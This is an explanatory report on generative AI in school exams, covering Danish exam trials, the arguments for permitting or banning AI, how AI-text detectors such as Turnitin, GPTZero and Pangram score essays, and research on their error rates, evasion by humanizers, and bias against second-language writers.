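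An expert group on ChatGPT recommended in 2024 that exams test students both with and without digital tools. The national agency for education and quality, STUK, put this into practice through a trial in English at the general upper secondary schools. Under STUK's *Forsøg med prøverne i engelsk A (stx)* (2025), its August 2025 invitation to schools, up to 15 schools could enter two final-year classes each for the summer 2026 exams. Schools volunteered, but they had to enter whole classes, and the marks counted towards the students' diplomas.

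In the oral exam, each student got a question and had 60 minutes to prepare. While preparing, she could use any tool, including generative AI, but could not communicate with anyone. The 30-minute examination began with her presentation, which STUK cut from eight minutes to seven. In the conversation that followed, the examiner gave her an extract from a text she had studied, and she had to read it aloud, analyse it and connect it to her question.

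Students could get a polished presentation from a chatbot, but the presentation took up less than a quarter of the examination. For the rest, they had to speak English, discuss literature or society and work with a text in front of them. STUK used the same marking criteria as in the ordinary oral.

The same students also took a new written exam without AI. Part of it was on paper with no aids. They typed the longer essay into a closed text field where they couldn't paste text or check spelling, and STUK reduced its required length from 900–1,200 words to 750–1,000. BGNES's *Artificial intelligence will soon be allowed in high school exams in Denmark*, a news agency report of the announcement, mentions only the oral half, which makes the experiment seem more permissive than it was.

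STUK planned to compare the trial with the ordinary exams after the summer, using marks, reported suspicions of cheating and the views of schools, teachers and examiners. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the results. The comparison will need some care because the schools volunteered and the exams changed in several ways at once.

*Evaluering af prøveforsøg* (Strandby, Kjer and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation for STUK, reports results from an earlier Danish trial in marketing, a subject at the business-oriented upper secondary schools. In summer 2025, 492 students at ten schools wrote a project report during the course, nearly all of them in groups, and then took an oral exam on it. They could use generative AI for the report, and the examiners also judged how the students had worked, including any use of AI.

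Of the students who answered the survey, 92% had used AI for the project. Most used it for research and ideas (84%), while 36% used it to improve their language and 30% to help structure the report. Teachers generally disagreed that AI made it harder to judge what a student could do. Several said in interviews that the format spared them some of the stress of suspecting students of cheating. One teacher reasoned that it was not a big problem if AI had written a passage, as long as the student could explain and defend it.

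Students were less sure that the format prevented cheating. In a survey, 28% agreed that it made cheating harder and 27% disagreed, but these percentages are approximate because only a third of the students responded.

Marks were also higher, averaging 7.5 on the Danish scale, which runs from −3 to 12, compared with 6.3 in the ordinary oral exam and 6.0 in the ordinary written exam at the same schools in 2024. Strandby and colleagues could not explain the difference. The new exam may have let students show more of what they knew, as their teachers believed, or the schools may have entered their better classes. AI may also have made the reports better, as 88% of the students thought it could. The cause matters for deciding whether to make the format permanent, because if AI improved the reports, some of the increase came from the software.

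Both trials counted towards real qualifications, so Denmark is a small exception to Mackinnon's statement that no OECD member allowed AI in exams. But Denmark is not becoming generally more permissive. In August 2026 a new minister, Magnus Heunicke, announced emergency measures against AI cheating, including an oral defence of one written project and software that monitors screens in exams, according to B.T.'s *Gymnasieelevers skærme skal overvåges i kamp mod AI-snyd* (2026).

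### Permission or prohibition

The usual argument for letting students use AI is that they will work with it for the rest of their lives. Mattias Tesfaye, the Danish minister who announced the English trial, said that students should develop in both the analogue and digital worlds to be ready for "the reality after school". JCQ accepts that AI is becoming useful at work, but argues that students must still show their own knowledge and skills to earn a qualification. These positions are compatible, because a school can teach students to use AI and separately test whether they can spot its errors. A historian who uses AI, for example, still needs to notice when its account of July 1914 is wrong.

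A stronger argument for prohibition is that students lose practice when they use AI. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told schools in its *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), "When AI does the work, students don't learn." *Gymnasielærere om årets studenter* (Elmelund, 2026) reports interviews with 25 Danish upper secondary teachers about the first students to have had AI available throughout their three years. The teachers described a marked fall in learning and in students' confidence. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common this is, but the teachers came from all over the country and largely agreed.

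B.T.'s *Resultater i skriftlig dansk tager nyt dyk i gymnasierne* (2026) reports that the average mark in written Danish at general upper secondary schools fell from 6.8 in 2018 to 6.2 in 2026, and that Heunicke pointed to AI. ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of that period, and the two averages can't show whether AI contributed to the later part of the fall, though it may well have.

A ban protects students' practice only if they obey it, and they are less likely to obey it if they think nobody else does. *Elevers brug af AI i gymnasiet* (2026), a survey by the Danish Evaluation Institute (EVA), found that about two-thirds of upper secondary students believed that more than half their classmates had used AI to cheat. Students who expected more of their classmates to have AI write an assignment were more likely to do so themselves. Nearly half were at least somewhat worried that their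 classmates' use of AI would make it harder to get good marks.

This gives supporters of permission an argument about fairness. Allowing everyone to use AI removes the disadvantage that honest students face when many others ignore a ban. The argument works best when the school provides the tool, because otherwise some families will pay for a better one. It is less convincing about learning. EVA also found problematic uses of AI more common among boys and among students who had arrived with low marks, so general permission could do most harm to students who already need more practice.

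Translation raises a separate question of access. The art student's translations broke the British rules, whereas a Danish trial in maths for adults allowed students to translate the questions and their answers with programs such as Google Translate, but forbade chatbots that write text. The ministry wanted to test maths without penalising people for weak Danish, which was reasonable because the exam was not meant to measure Danish. The same permission would make no sense in a language exam. Deciding what a task is meant to measure settles many of these cases.

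Permission may also make students more honest. Danske Gymnasier's *5 forslag til hvordan AI imødegås i gymnasiet* (2025), a set of proposals from the Danish upper secondary schools' association, called for trials of exams that allow AI. In one version, students would build a portfolio, using AI if they wished, and then take an oral exam on it. They would have little reason to hide what they used, and the marketing teachers' relief suggests that this makes a difference. The oral exam is still necessary, because if a teacher allows AI throughout and marks only the finished essay, the mark will be weak evidence of what students can do, even if they are honest about using AI.

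Rules that allow some AI are the hardest to enforce. A teacher can enforce a ban in a supervised classroom, and full permission needs no enforcement. But when a student works at home, the teacher can't see whether she asked the chatbot for three ideas or a complete argument, or whether she acknowledged every paragraph it wrote. JCQ's screenshots help a teacher check the students who declare their use. Detectors may miss the others, and JCQ warns that detection scores fall when students edit AI text.

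The British rule also gives students a reason to hide their AI use. Our history student gets no credit for the paragraph on naval rivalry if she declares that she used AI for it, but she keeps the marks if she hides this and nobody notices. The penalties for hiding AI use are much heavier than the marks at stake, so honesty is still the safer choice if teachers or detectors catch enough of the students who lie.

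## How an AI-text detector scores an essay

When a student hides her use of AI, the teacher usually has only the finished essay to go on, and can run it through an AI-text detector. Three commercial detectors come up repeatedly in research: GPTZero, Pangram and the one that Turnitin has added to its plagiarism checker. The companies keep the inner workings of their models secret, but they have published enough to show how a detector comes to flag an essay.

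### From essay to flag

Suppose the teacher submits our history student's 1,500 words on the First World War to Turnitin. The software first removes headings, lists, tables, references and anything else that isn't a prose sentence. It needs at least 300 words of prose to give a score. A model then scores each remaining sentence in context from 0 to 1, and labels a sentence as AI if its score is above a set threshold. Turnitin introduced the current English version in October 2026. An earlier version scored longer segments and highlighted those above 0.8, according to the University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin*.

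The essay's score is the share of its sentences that the software labelled as AI. If the essay has 60 prose sentences and 18 of them cross the threshold, the teacher sees 30%, with those sentences highlighted. If only 11 cross it, the score is 18%, but the teacher sees an asterisk and no highlighting. Turnitin hides scores from 1% to 19% because its tests found more false positives in that range. It has done so since July 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's guide to the report, *Turnitin*.

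GPTZero estimates the probability that a whole document was written by a human, by AI or by both, and also scores each sentence. According to Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *GPTZero*, the software cuts a long text into windows, scores each one and combines the results, then adjusts the final scores to reduce false positives. They list the average, the median and the maximum as possible ways of combining the window scores, but don't say which one the product uses.

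How a detector combines the scores from an essay's windows can decide whether the essay gets flagged. Suppose the student's paragraph on naval rivalry came from a chatbot and fills one window of five. That window scores 0.95 and the other four score 0.05. The essay then scores 0.95 if the detector takes the maximum, 0.23 if it takes the average and 0.05 if it takes the median.

Pangram also scores a text in segments, then gives an overall likelihood of AI and a label, which is "mixed" if some segments look human and others don't. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used it to check 186,000 newspaper articles. They warn that the mixed label does not show what the AI was used for.

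### How predictable the words are

Early detectors relied on the fact that language models tend to produce predictable text. A model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word), and it mostly picks words that are probable after the ones before. Software can therefore take a finished essay, run it through a model and record how probable each word was. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

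perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of words, p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives the five words of "Germany invaded Belgium in 1914" probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.002. The sentence's perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.002, or about 3.5. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three or four equally likely words. If the student writes "Germany gatecrashed Belgium in 1914" instead, and the verb's probability falls to 0.0001 while the others stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 15.8, so a single odd verb makes the sentence look much more human.

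According to Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, the original GPTZero combined perplexity with burstiness, which measures how much perplexity varies within a text. They also note that perplexity is very low for any text that appeared often in the model's training data, so a detector of this kind can flag the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. A student who writes in short, conventional sentences can be wrongly flagged for a similar reason.

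Later methods tried to correct for text that is predictable for innocent reasons. The method in *DetectGPT* (2023) compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which introduced a quicker variant, breaks the original procedure into three steps:

1. A small model makes many copies of the passage, changing a few words in each.
2. A larger model works out the probability of the original and of every copy.
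3. The software compares them. If nearly every change made the passage less probable, it was probably AI text, because a model's own wording tends to sit near a peak of probability. Changes to a human passage lower its probability less consistently.

An unusual prompt can give a chatbot's essay a high perplexity, meaning that its words are hard for a language model to predict. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) describes a detector, Binoculars, that uses two models to correct for this. It divides the essay's perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the second model's choices of next word are to the first. If the essay is no harder to predict than the second model's writing would be at the same points, the ratio is low and the software flags the essay.

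None of these methods requires training on examples of AI writing, which made them attractive when new models were appearing every few months. But they work best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and schools can't get these for most commercial chatbots. Using a substitute model can give the wrong answer. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) used an older model, Falcon-7B, to score text from two models that OpenAI has released for download. Falcon-7B typically rated the smaller model's text as less probable than human writing and the larger model's text as more probable. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of AI would therefore tend to get the smaller model's text and human writing the wrong way round. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of many detectors, also found that perplexity runs opposite to what one would expect for modern models. When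 Adam and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from four recent chatbots, it detected only 42% of them at a setting that flagged 1% of human essays.

### Learning from examples

The main commercial detectors are now trained classifiers. These models learn to tell human writing from AI writing using many labelled examples of each, and their developers don't specify which features to look for.

Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, describe how the company trained its detector as of 2024. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For each one they used in training, they had a language model write a "mirror" of similar length on the same subject. For a student essay, they asked the model to suggest a title, then had it write an essay with that title. Without this pairing, the classifier might have learned which subjects chatbots tend to write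 about, or how long their answers usually are. Emi and Spero also removed giveaways, such as the opening line "here is an essay".

They then ran the partly trained classifier on the remaining human documents, made mirrors of some that it wrongly flagged, and trained it again. They repeated this until the classifier stopped improving. On human documents they had set aside, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. Student writing was one of the smaller categories, with about 23,000 documents against 15 million reviews, and there were too few essays to include in the retraining. The classifier got better at student essays anyway, apparently because of the retraining on other kinds of text.

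GPTZero also trains on far more news than schoolwork, with 16 million news documents and 234,000 essays. Adam and colleagues describe one collection in which the human texts were entirely in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal formatting. A classifier could have scored very well on that collection by spotting the spaces. GPTZero's developers look for such quirks and remove them before training. They also train the detector on AI text that they have put through paraphrasing tools and humanizers, which are programs that rewrite AI text to avoid detection.

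Turnitin discloses less about its scoring method. It trains its classifier on its own large collection of academic writing and says it took care to include second-language writers and less common subjects. It did not program the model to measure perplexity or burstiness, although it says its classifiers pick up differences in word probability. The company acknowledges it can't always explain individual predictions in simple terms.

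A classifier can be unreliable on text unlike its training examples. The newest models that Turnitin lists as detectable came out in March 2026, so a student may well be using a later one. A detector can still catch text from models it wasn't trained on, because chatbots have many habits in common. In Emi and Spero's tests, Pangram caught at least 99.6% of the texts from each of seven models absent from its training data. Still, Adam and colleagues count new models among the main difficulties for any detector, and companies have to keep retraining theirs.

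### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that the company running a chatbot would build into its text, so a detector would not have to guess from style. In the best-known scheme, a secret rule uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the chatbot favours green words when choosing the next one. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the rule can detect the signal by counting the green words.

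If half of the vocabulary is green for each word, a student's 200-word passage should contain about 100 green words, while a watermarked passage might contain 150. The chance of a human reaching 150 is far less than one in a billion, whether they write plainly or elaborately. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which this scheme caught 99.8% of AI texts and flagged 1% of human news articles.

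Schools can't rely on watermarks because adding one requires the cooperation of the company that runs the chatbot. Every major company would have to do this, or students could switch to a chatbot without a watermark. Students could also download a model and run it themselves, without going through any company.

Rewriting also removes the signal, since new words fall on the green list only by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues put watermarked passages of about 300 tokens through a paraphrasing model several times, and the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also showed that an outsider could question the chatbot repeatedly and learn enough of the green list to write text that the detector wrongly flagged as AI-written.

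### Setting the threshold

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-written. Its detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and those it misses are false negatives. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flagged every essay would have a perfect detection rate but a false positive rate of 100%.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Imagine a detector that scores 100 essays by students and 100 by chatbots, with these invented results:

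| Threshold | Student essays flagged | Chatbot essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 72 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 spares 11 honest students from being flagged and lets 25 more chatbot essays through. The right setting depends on how many missed cases are worth accepting to avoid one false accusation. A school or exam board should decide this, but in practice the software company usually does. Turnitin aims to keep its false positive rate for documents below 1% and accepts that it will therefore miss some AI text. Before each update, it tests its model on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release.

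Researchers show a detector's performance at every threshold with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They plot the false positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side, and each threshold gives one point on the curve. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one.

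A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still miss many AI-written texts at the threshold in use. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on research paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and on versions that Google's Gemini had rewritten to improve the prose. Pangram's AUROC was 0.98 and GPTZero's was 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged only 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero only 38%. A lower threshold would have caught more of the rewritten versions.

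The threshold may have to move a long way to make much difference. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram on abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and found that it missed 10.5% of the AI versions at a threshold of 0.4 and 13.8% at 0.6. This is probably because a trained classifier gives most texts a score close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the threshold affects few of them.

### A limit on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can exceed a certain AUROC. The limit depends on the total variation distance between human and AI writing, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

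The total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible gap between the share of AI essays and the share of human essays in the same collection of texts. If one collection contains 70% of AI essays and 20% of human essays, and no other collection gives a wider gap, the TV is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) writes this as the maximum of |P(human text is in E) − P(AI text is in E)| over every possible collection E.

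The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human essays is the largest possible difference between the share of AI essays and the share of human essays that fall in the same set. The essays a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than the TV. If the TV is 0.5 and a school tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 51% of AI essays.

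This also limits the area under the ROC curve. The best possible curve starts at a height equal to the TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches the top of the plot. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Multiplied out, this gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is 0.5, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At a 1% false positive rate, that detector can catch at most 51% of AI-written essays. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that detecting plagiarism calls for a false positive rate below 1% and a detection rate above 90%. That requires a TV above 0.89, which means human and AI writing can hardly overlap.

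The gap between human and AI writing is hard to measure. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it will shrink as models improve. They estimated the distance between ordinary web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the larger versions came closer. But GPT-2 did little except imitate web text, whereas companies train today's chatbots further to be helpful and polite, which gives their writing a distinct style.

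The theorem also implies that the distance is large whenever a detector performs well. In Adam and colleagues' tests, GPTZero caught 99.7% of essays by four recent chatbots with a false positive rate below 1%, so the TV for those essays was at least 0.98. The limit therefore doesn't prevent detectors from catching essays copied straight from a chatbot. It matters more when a student has the chatbot imitate her own writing or puts the text through a humanizer, since both are meant to reduce the distance.

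Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single sample, and a detector can use several. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is 0.1, the AUROC for one sample can't exceed about 0.6, barely better than guessing. But the TV between two collections of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, so detection stays possible in principle unless human and AI writing are exactly alike. The amount of text required rises with 1/TV², so a detector needs roughly four times as much if the single-sample TV halves.

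Both results are correct, and which one matters more depends on how much text there is from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a suspicious social media account, which may have thousands of posts. A school essay is much shorter, and its sentences depend on one another, so each adds less evidence than an independent sample would. A longer essay still gives a detector more evidence, which is one reason detectors have a minimum length.

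A teacher could also score several essays by the same student together, but this works only if the student used AI in all of them. Five honest essays would dilute the evidence from one written by a chatbot. Combining essays also won't clear an innocent student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, because the detector is likely to make the same mistake on every essay.

### What the score leaves out

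A score of 50% can easily mislead a teacher, because detectors use percentages for different things. Adam and colleagues point out that a detector with only two categories, human and AI, might give 50% either because it assigns a 100% probability that AI wrote half the essay or because it assigns a 50% probability that AI wrote all of it. GPTZero added its mixed category partly to separate the two cases.

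Turnitin's percentage is the share of sentences that the software flags as AI-written. This is not the same as the share of the essay that AI wrote, because it leaves out the text the software discarded at the start and depends on a threshold that errs towards missing AI text. Turnitin says a document that scores 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. With only a few hundred words, the prediction tends to be all or nothing, so the software may flag a short piece as entirely AI-written when the student wrote part of it.

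No detector measures who did the thinking. Our history student could take her whole argument from a chatbot, write it up in her own words and get a low score, although the British exam boards would call this misuse. A classmate who worked out his own argument and had a chatbot tidy his prose could get a high one. Karr and colleagues stress that scores can't show what the AI changed or how much of the analysis is the author's. GPTZero has a separate label for human text that AI has polished, and it classified 90% of such texts correctly in its developers' test. But a teacher still has to decide whether the rules for the task allowed polishing.

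A plagiarism checker gives a teacher much better evidence than an AI detector does. Turnitin's Similarity score is the share of a submission that matches text in the company's collection, and the teacher can compare the student's paragraph with the original to judge whether the student copied it. An AI flag comes with no original, since the only copy of the chatbot's text may be in the student's account. The detector's highlighting shows which sentences scored high, and a GPTZero feature ranks sentences by how much each one affects the result. Both help explain how the software calculated the score, but neither shows where the words came from. Turnitin also says that the same essay can get a different AI percentage if the teacher resubmits it after a software update.

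In principle, AI companies could store everything their chatbots write and let schools search it for passages similar to a student's essay. Sadasivan and colleagues note that this would reduce users' privacy, since the company would be keeping their conversations for others to search. They also found a way to frame an innocent student. Anyone with an essay she wrote herself, including a teacher, could ask the chatbot to paraphrase it. The database would then contain a close match, and in their experiments the detector wrongly flagged the original text every time.

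## How often detectors are wrong

Researchers can measure a detector's false positives fairly directly, because hardly anyone wrote with AI before ChatGPT came out. If a detector flags an essay from 2019, it is almost certainly wrong. The share of AI-written essays that a detector catches is harder to measure, because nobody knows for sure which of today's students used AI. Researchers instead generate AI essays themselves and hope that these resemble what students hand in.

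### Results from 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers, written for the TOEFL English test, through seven detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, reports that the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and that there were only two essays no detector flagged. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 11.6%. On essays by American-born eighth-graders the detectors were "near-perfect", according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

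In 2023, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors and found them "neither accurate nor reliable". In 2024, another team published RAID, a large public collection of human and AI text for testing detectors, but its AI texts come from models that are now old.

People still quote the 61% figure in arguments about detectors. It showed that a detector can penalise plain English, but it applies to tools from early 2023, and *Who Wrote This?* cautions that it may not hold for current ones. The leading commercial detectors are now trained classifiers, and researchers who tested them in 2025 and 2026 got very different results.

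### Unedited text

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news articles, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. They had four language models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each passage. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI ones. A third commercial detector, Originality.ai, flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

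Moving GPTZero's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 made no difference to its false positives, so a cautious school couldn't have avoided them that way.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ran a similar test on the June 2026 versions of the detectors. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. For the AI sample, Epoch AI gave three recent models short prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Of the 297 resulting passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

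Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, before choosing one for *Synthetic Sources?*, their study of how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages. Neither detector made a mistake on 200 human texts from the RAID dataset or on 200 texts that the researchers generated with GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Karr and colleagues (see the last section) also found no false positives among their 306 research abstracts from 2013–15.

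A detector that flags none of 306 human texts could still have a false positive rate near 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no flags would be 0.99 to the power of 306, or about 4.6%, which is unlikely but possible. When a detector flags no human texts, the upper limit on its false positive rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged | Highest true rate compatible with zero flags |
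|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

The limit for Epoch AI is slightly optimistic, because each author contributed five passages and a detector that misjudges one is more likely to misjudge others by the same author. Karr and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0% to 0%, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling their own results. None of the texts they resampled had been flagged, so no resample could contain a flag.

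The best evidence for schools comes from admissions essays, because they are short, answer a set question and are written to be judged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy at an American university. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six admissions rounds closed before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT (the 2022 deadline fell one day after its release), so thousands of the essays were almost certainly written by humans.

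GPTZero labelled between 0.1% and 0.3% of these essays as AI-written with high confidence, depending on the year, and Pangram labelled about 0.1% or fewer. Both detectors also have a "mixed" label, and counting it as a sign of AI use raises the rates about tenfold or more. Pangram then flagged 1.4% of essays in 2020 and 2.8% in 2022. GPTZero flagged 1.0% to 1.6% when its low-confidence results were counted as well. Some of the 2022 applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, so a few of those flags may be correct.

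How a school reads the labels therefore matters about as much as which of the two products it buys. A teacher who takes "mixed" as proof of cheating will get a much higher false positive rate than the company advertises.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first choose an acceptable false-positive rate. A school might accept one false flag in 200 human essays, for example, then adjust the detector's threshold on texts of known origin until it meets that cap. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram met this 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Their strictest cap, 0.01%, is less informative than it seems, because with 1,992 human passages it means no flags at all. An exam board that has kept coursework from before 2022 could run the same test on its own candidates' writing, but none appears to have published one.

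### Text that people and AI write together

Students who use AI often edit its output or ask it to edit their own writing. Among the American teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who used AI for schoolwork, more had rewritten an AI answer than had handed one in unchanged. Detectors are much less consistent on text edited in either way.

Karr and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. They took 642 abstracts from research papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write three more versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the full article, and a new abstract based on the article alone. They ran all the versions through two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, at a threshold of 0.5. Then they put everything through a humanizer, Undetectable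 AI, and ran the detectors again.

| Share of texts flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| AI rewrite with the article to hand | 80% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| New abstract by AI from the article | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

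Whether the flags on the rewritten abstracts are mistakes depends on the school's rules. The 64% is a detection rate if the school bans all AI use, but an alarming false positive rate if students may use AI to polish their own prose.

Karr and colleagues describe the lightest rewrite as a stand-in for the help that many guidelines permit. But they asked Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A student who only asks a chatbot to fix her commas would probably have a lower risk of being flagged.

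The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, since some of those researchers surely used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of the 2023–25 abstracts in chemistry and 27% of those in theology, and GPTZero's figures were lower but followed the same pattern. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and they warn schools to expect more flags outside the sciences. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology. If theologians' ordinary style triggered the detectors, some of these older abstracts should have been flagged too. More AI use among recent authors in these fields seems a better explanation, though Karr and colleagues could not check this.

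The same study also tested a cheaper method, using GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge the abstracts. The model flagged 47% of the originals from 2013–15 as AI-written. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it may get an answer little better than chance.

Published abstracts differ from school essays in length, polish and purpose, so these percentages won't carry over exactly, but the general pattern recurs in other studies. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that detectors did well on English-language essays written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, and worse on mixtures of the two. Even minor AI improvements to a human essay raised the false positive rate. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai classified 96% of Arabic articles correctly at first,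 with a false positive rate of 8%. Its accuracy dropped by more than two-thirds on articles polished by GPT-4o but hardly changed on articles lightly polished by Claude Sonnet 4, so a student's risk may depend on which chatbot she uses.

### Humanizers and imitation

Both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI versions that Karr and colleagues had put through the humanizer, including the abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch. They conclude that a student who openly uses AI to improve her own prose runs a greater risk than one who has a chatbot write everything and then disguises it.

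They acknowledge that this comparison mixes two definitions of an error, because it treats the polished abstract as the author's own work and the humanized one as the AI's. For a school that allows polishing, these are the right definitions and the conclusion holds. They also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still made sense. Humanizing lengthened the texts from 180 words to 229 on average and made their vocabulary less varied, so a student who disguised AI writing this way might get a lower mark.

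In 2025, Jabarian and Imas got a different result with another humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer AI passages after StealthGPT altered them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. The two studies also used different versions of the detectors, and both results were probably accurate at the time. Detector and humanizer companies update their products in response to each other. Undetectable AI offers customers their money back if a detector flags the rewritten text. A school that buys a detector because of one test can't assume that it will still catch humanized essays a year later.

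Students can also evade detection without special software. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Nearly all the misses were in non-fiction. With scientific writing, each detector missed about a quarter or more, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. With fiction, Pangram missed one passage in 99. A student could try this with her old essays, although they would give the model a less distinctive style to copy than a well-known writer's work.

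### Which writers detectors flag

Liang and colleagues' finding about second-language writers was the most serious charge against the early detectors. In the admissions essays, about half of which came from international applicants, Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate for those applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites another dataset on which carefully developed detectors were not biased against non-native speakers, and notes that Liang and colleagues' 2023 study was small. Turnitin has reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum.

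These results make a large bias in the best current detectors unlikely, at least against adults who write English well enough to apply to a competitive master's programme. The detectors could still be biased against a 15-year-old who started learning English two years ago. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a post from a British higher education think tank, concludes that false positives are worst among students who learned English later. That was true of the tools from 2023, but the admissions data suggest otherwise for GPTZero.

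*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free, publicly available detectors at their standard settings on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. The dataset contained 135,389 manuscripts, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor, and came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. False positive rates on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four methods that rely on simple word statistics flagged practically all of them.

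The corrected versions kept the same topic, argument and author, but the change in style raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and cut that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so they can't say whether the detectors wrongly flag second-language writers more often than others. They also didn't test commercial products. A low false positive rate isn't enough to recommend a free detector, since Binoculars caught fewer than half of the chatbot essays in the GPTZero developers' test.

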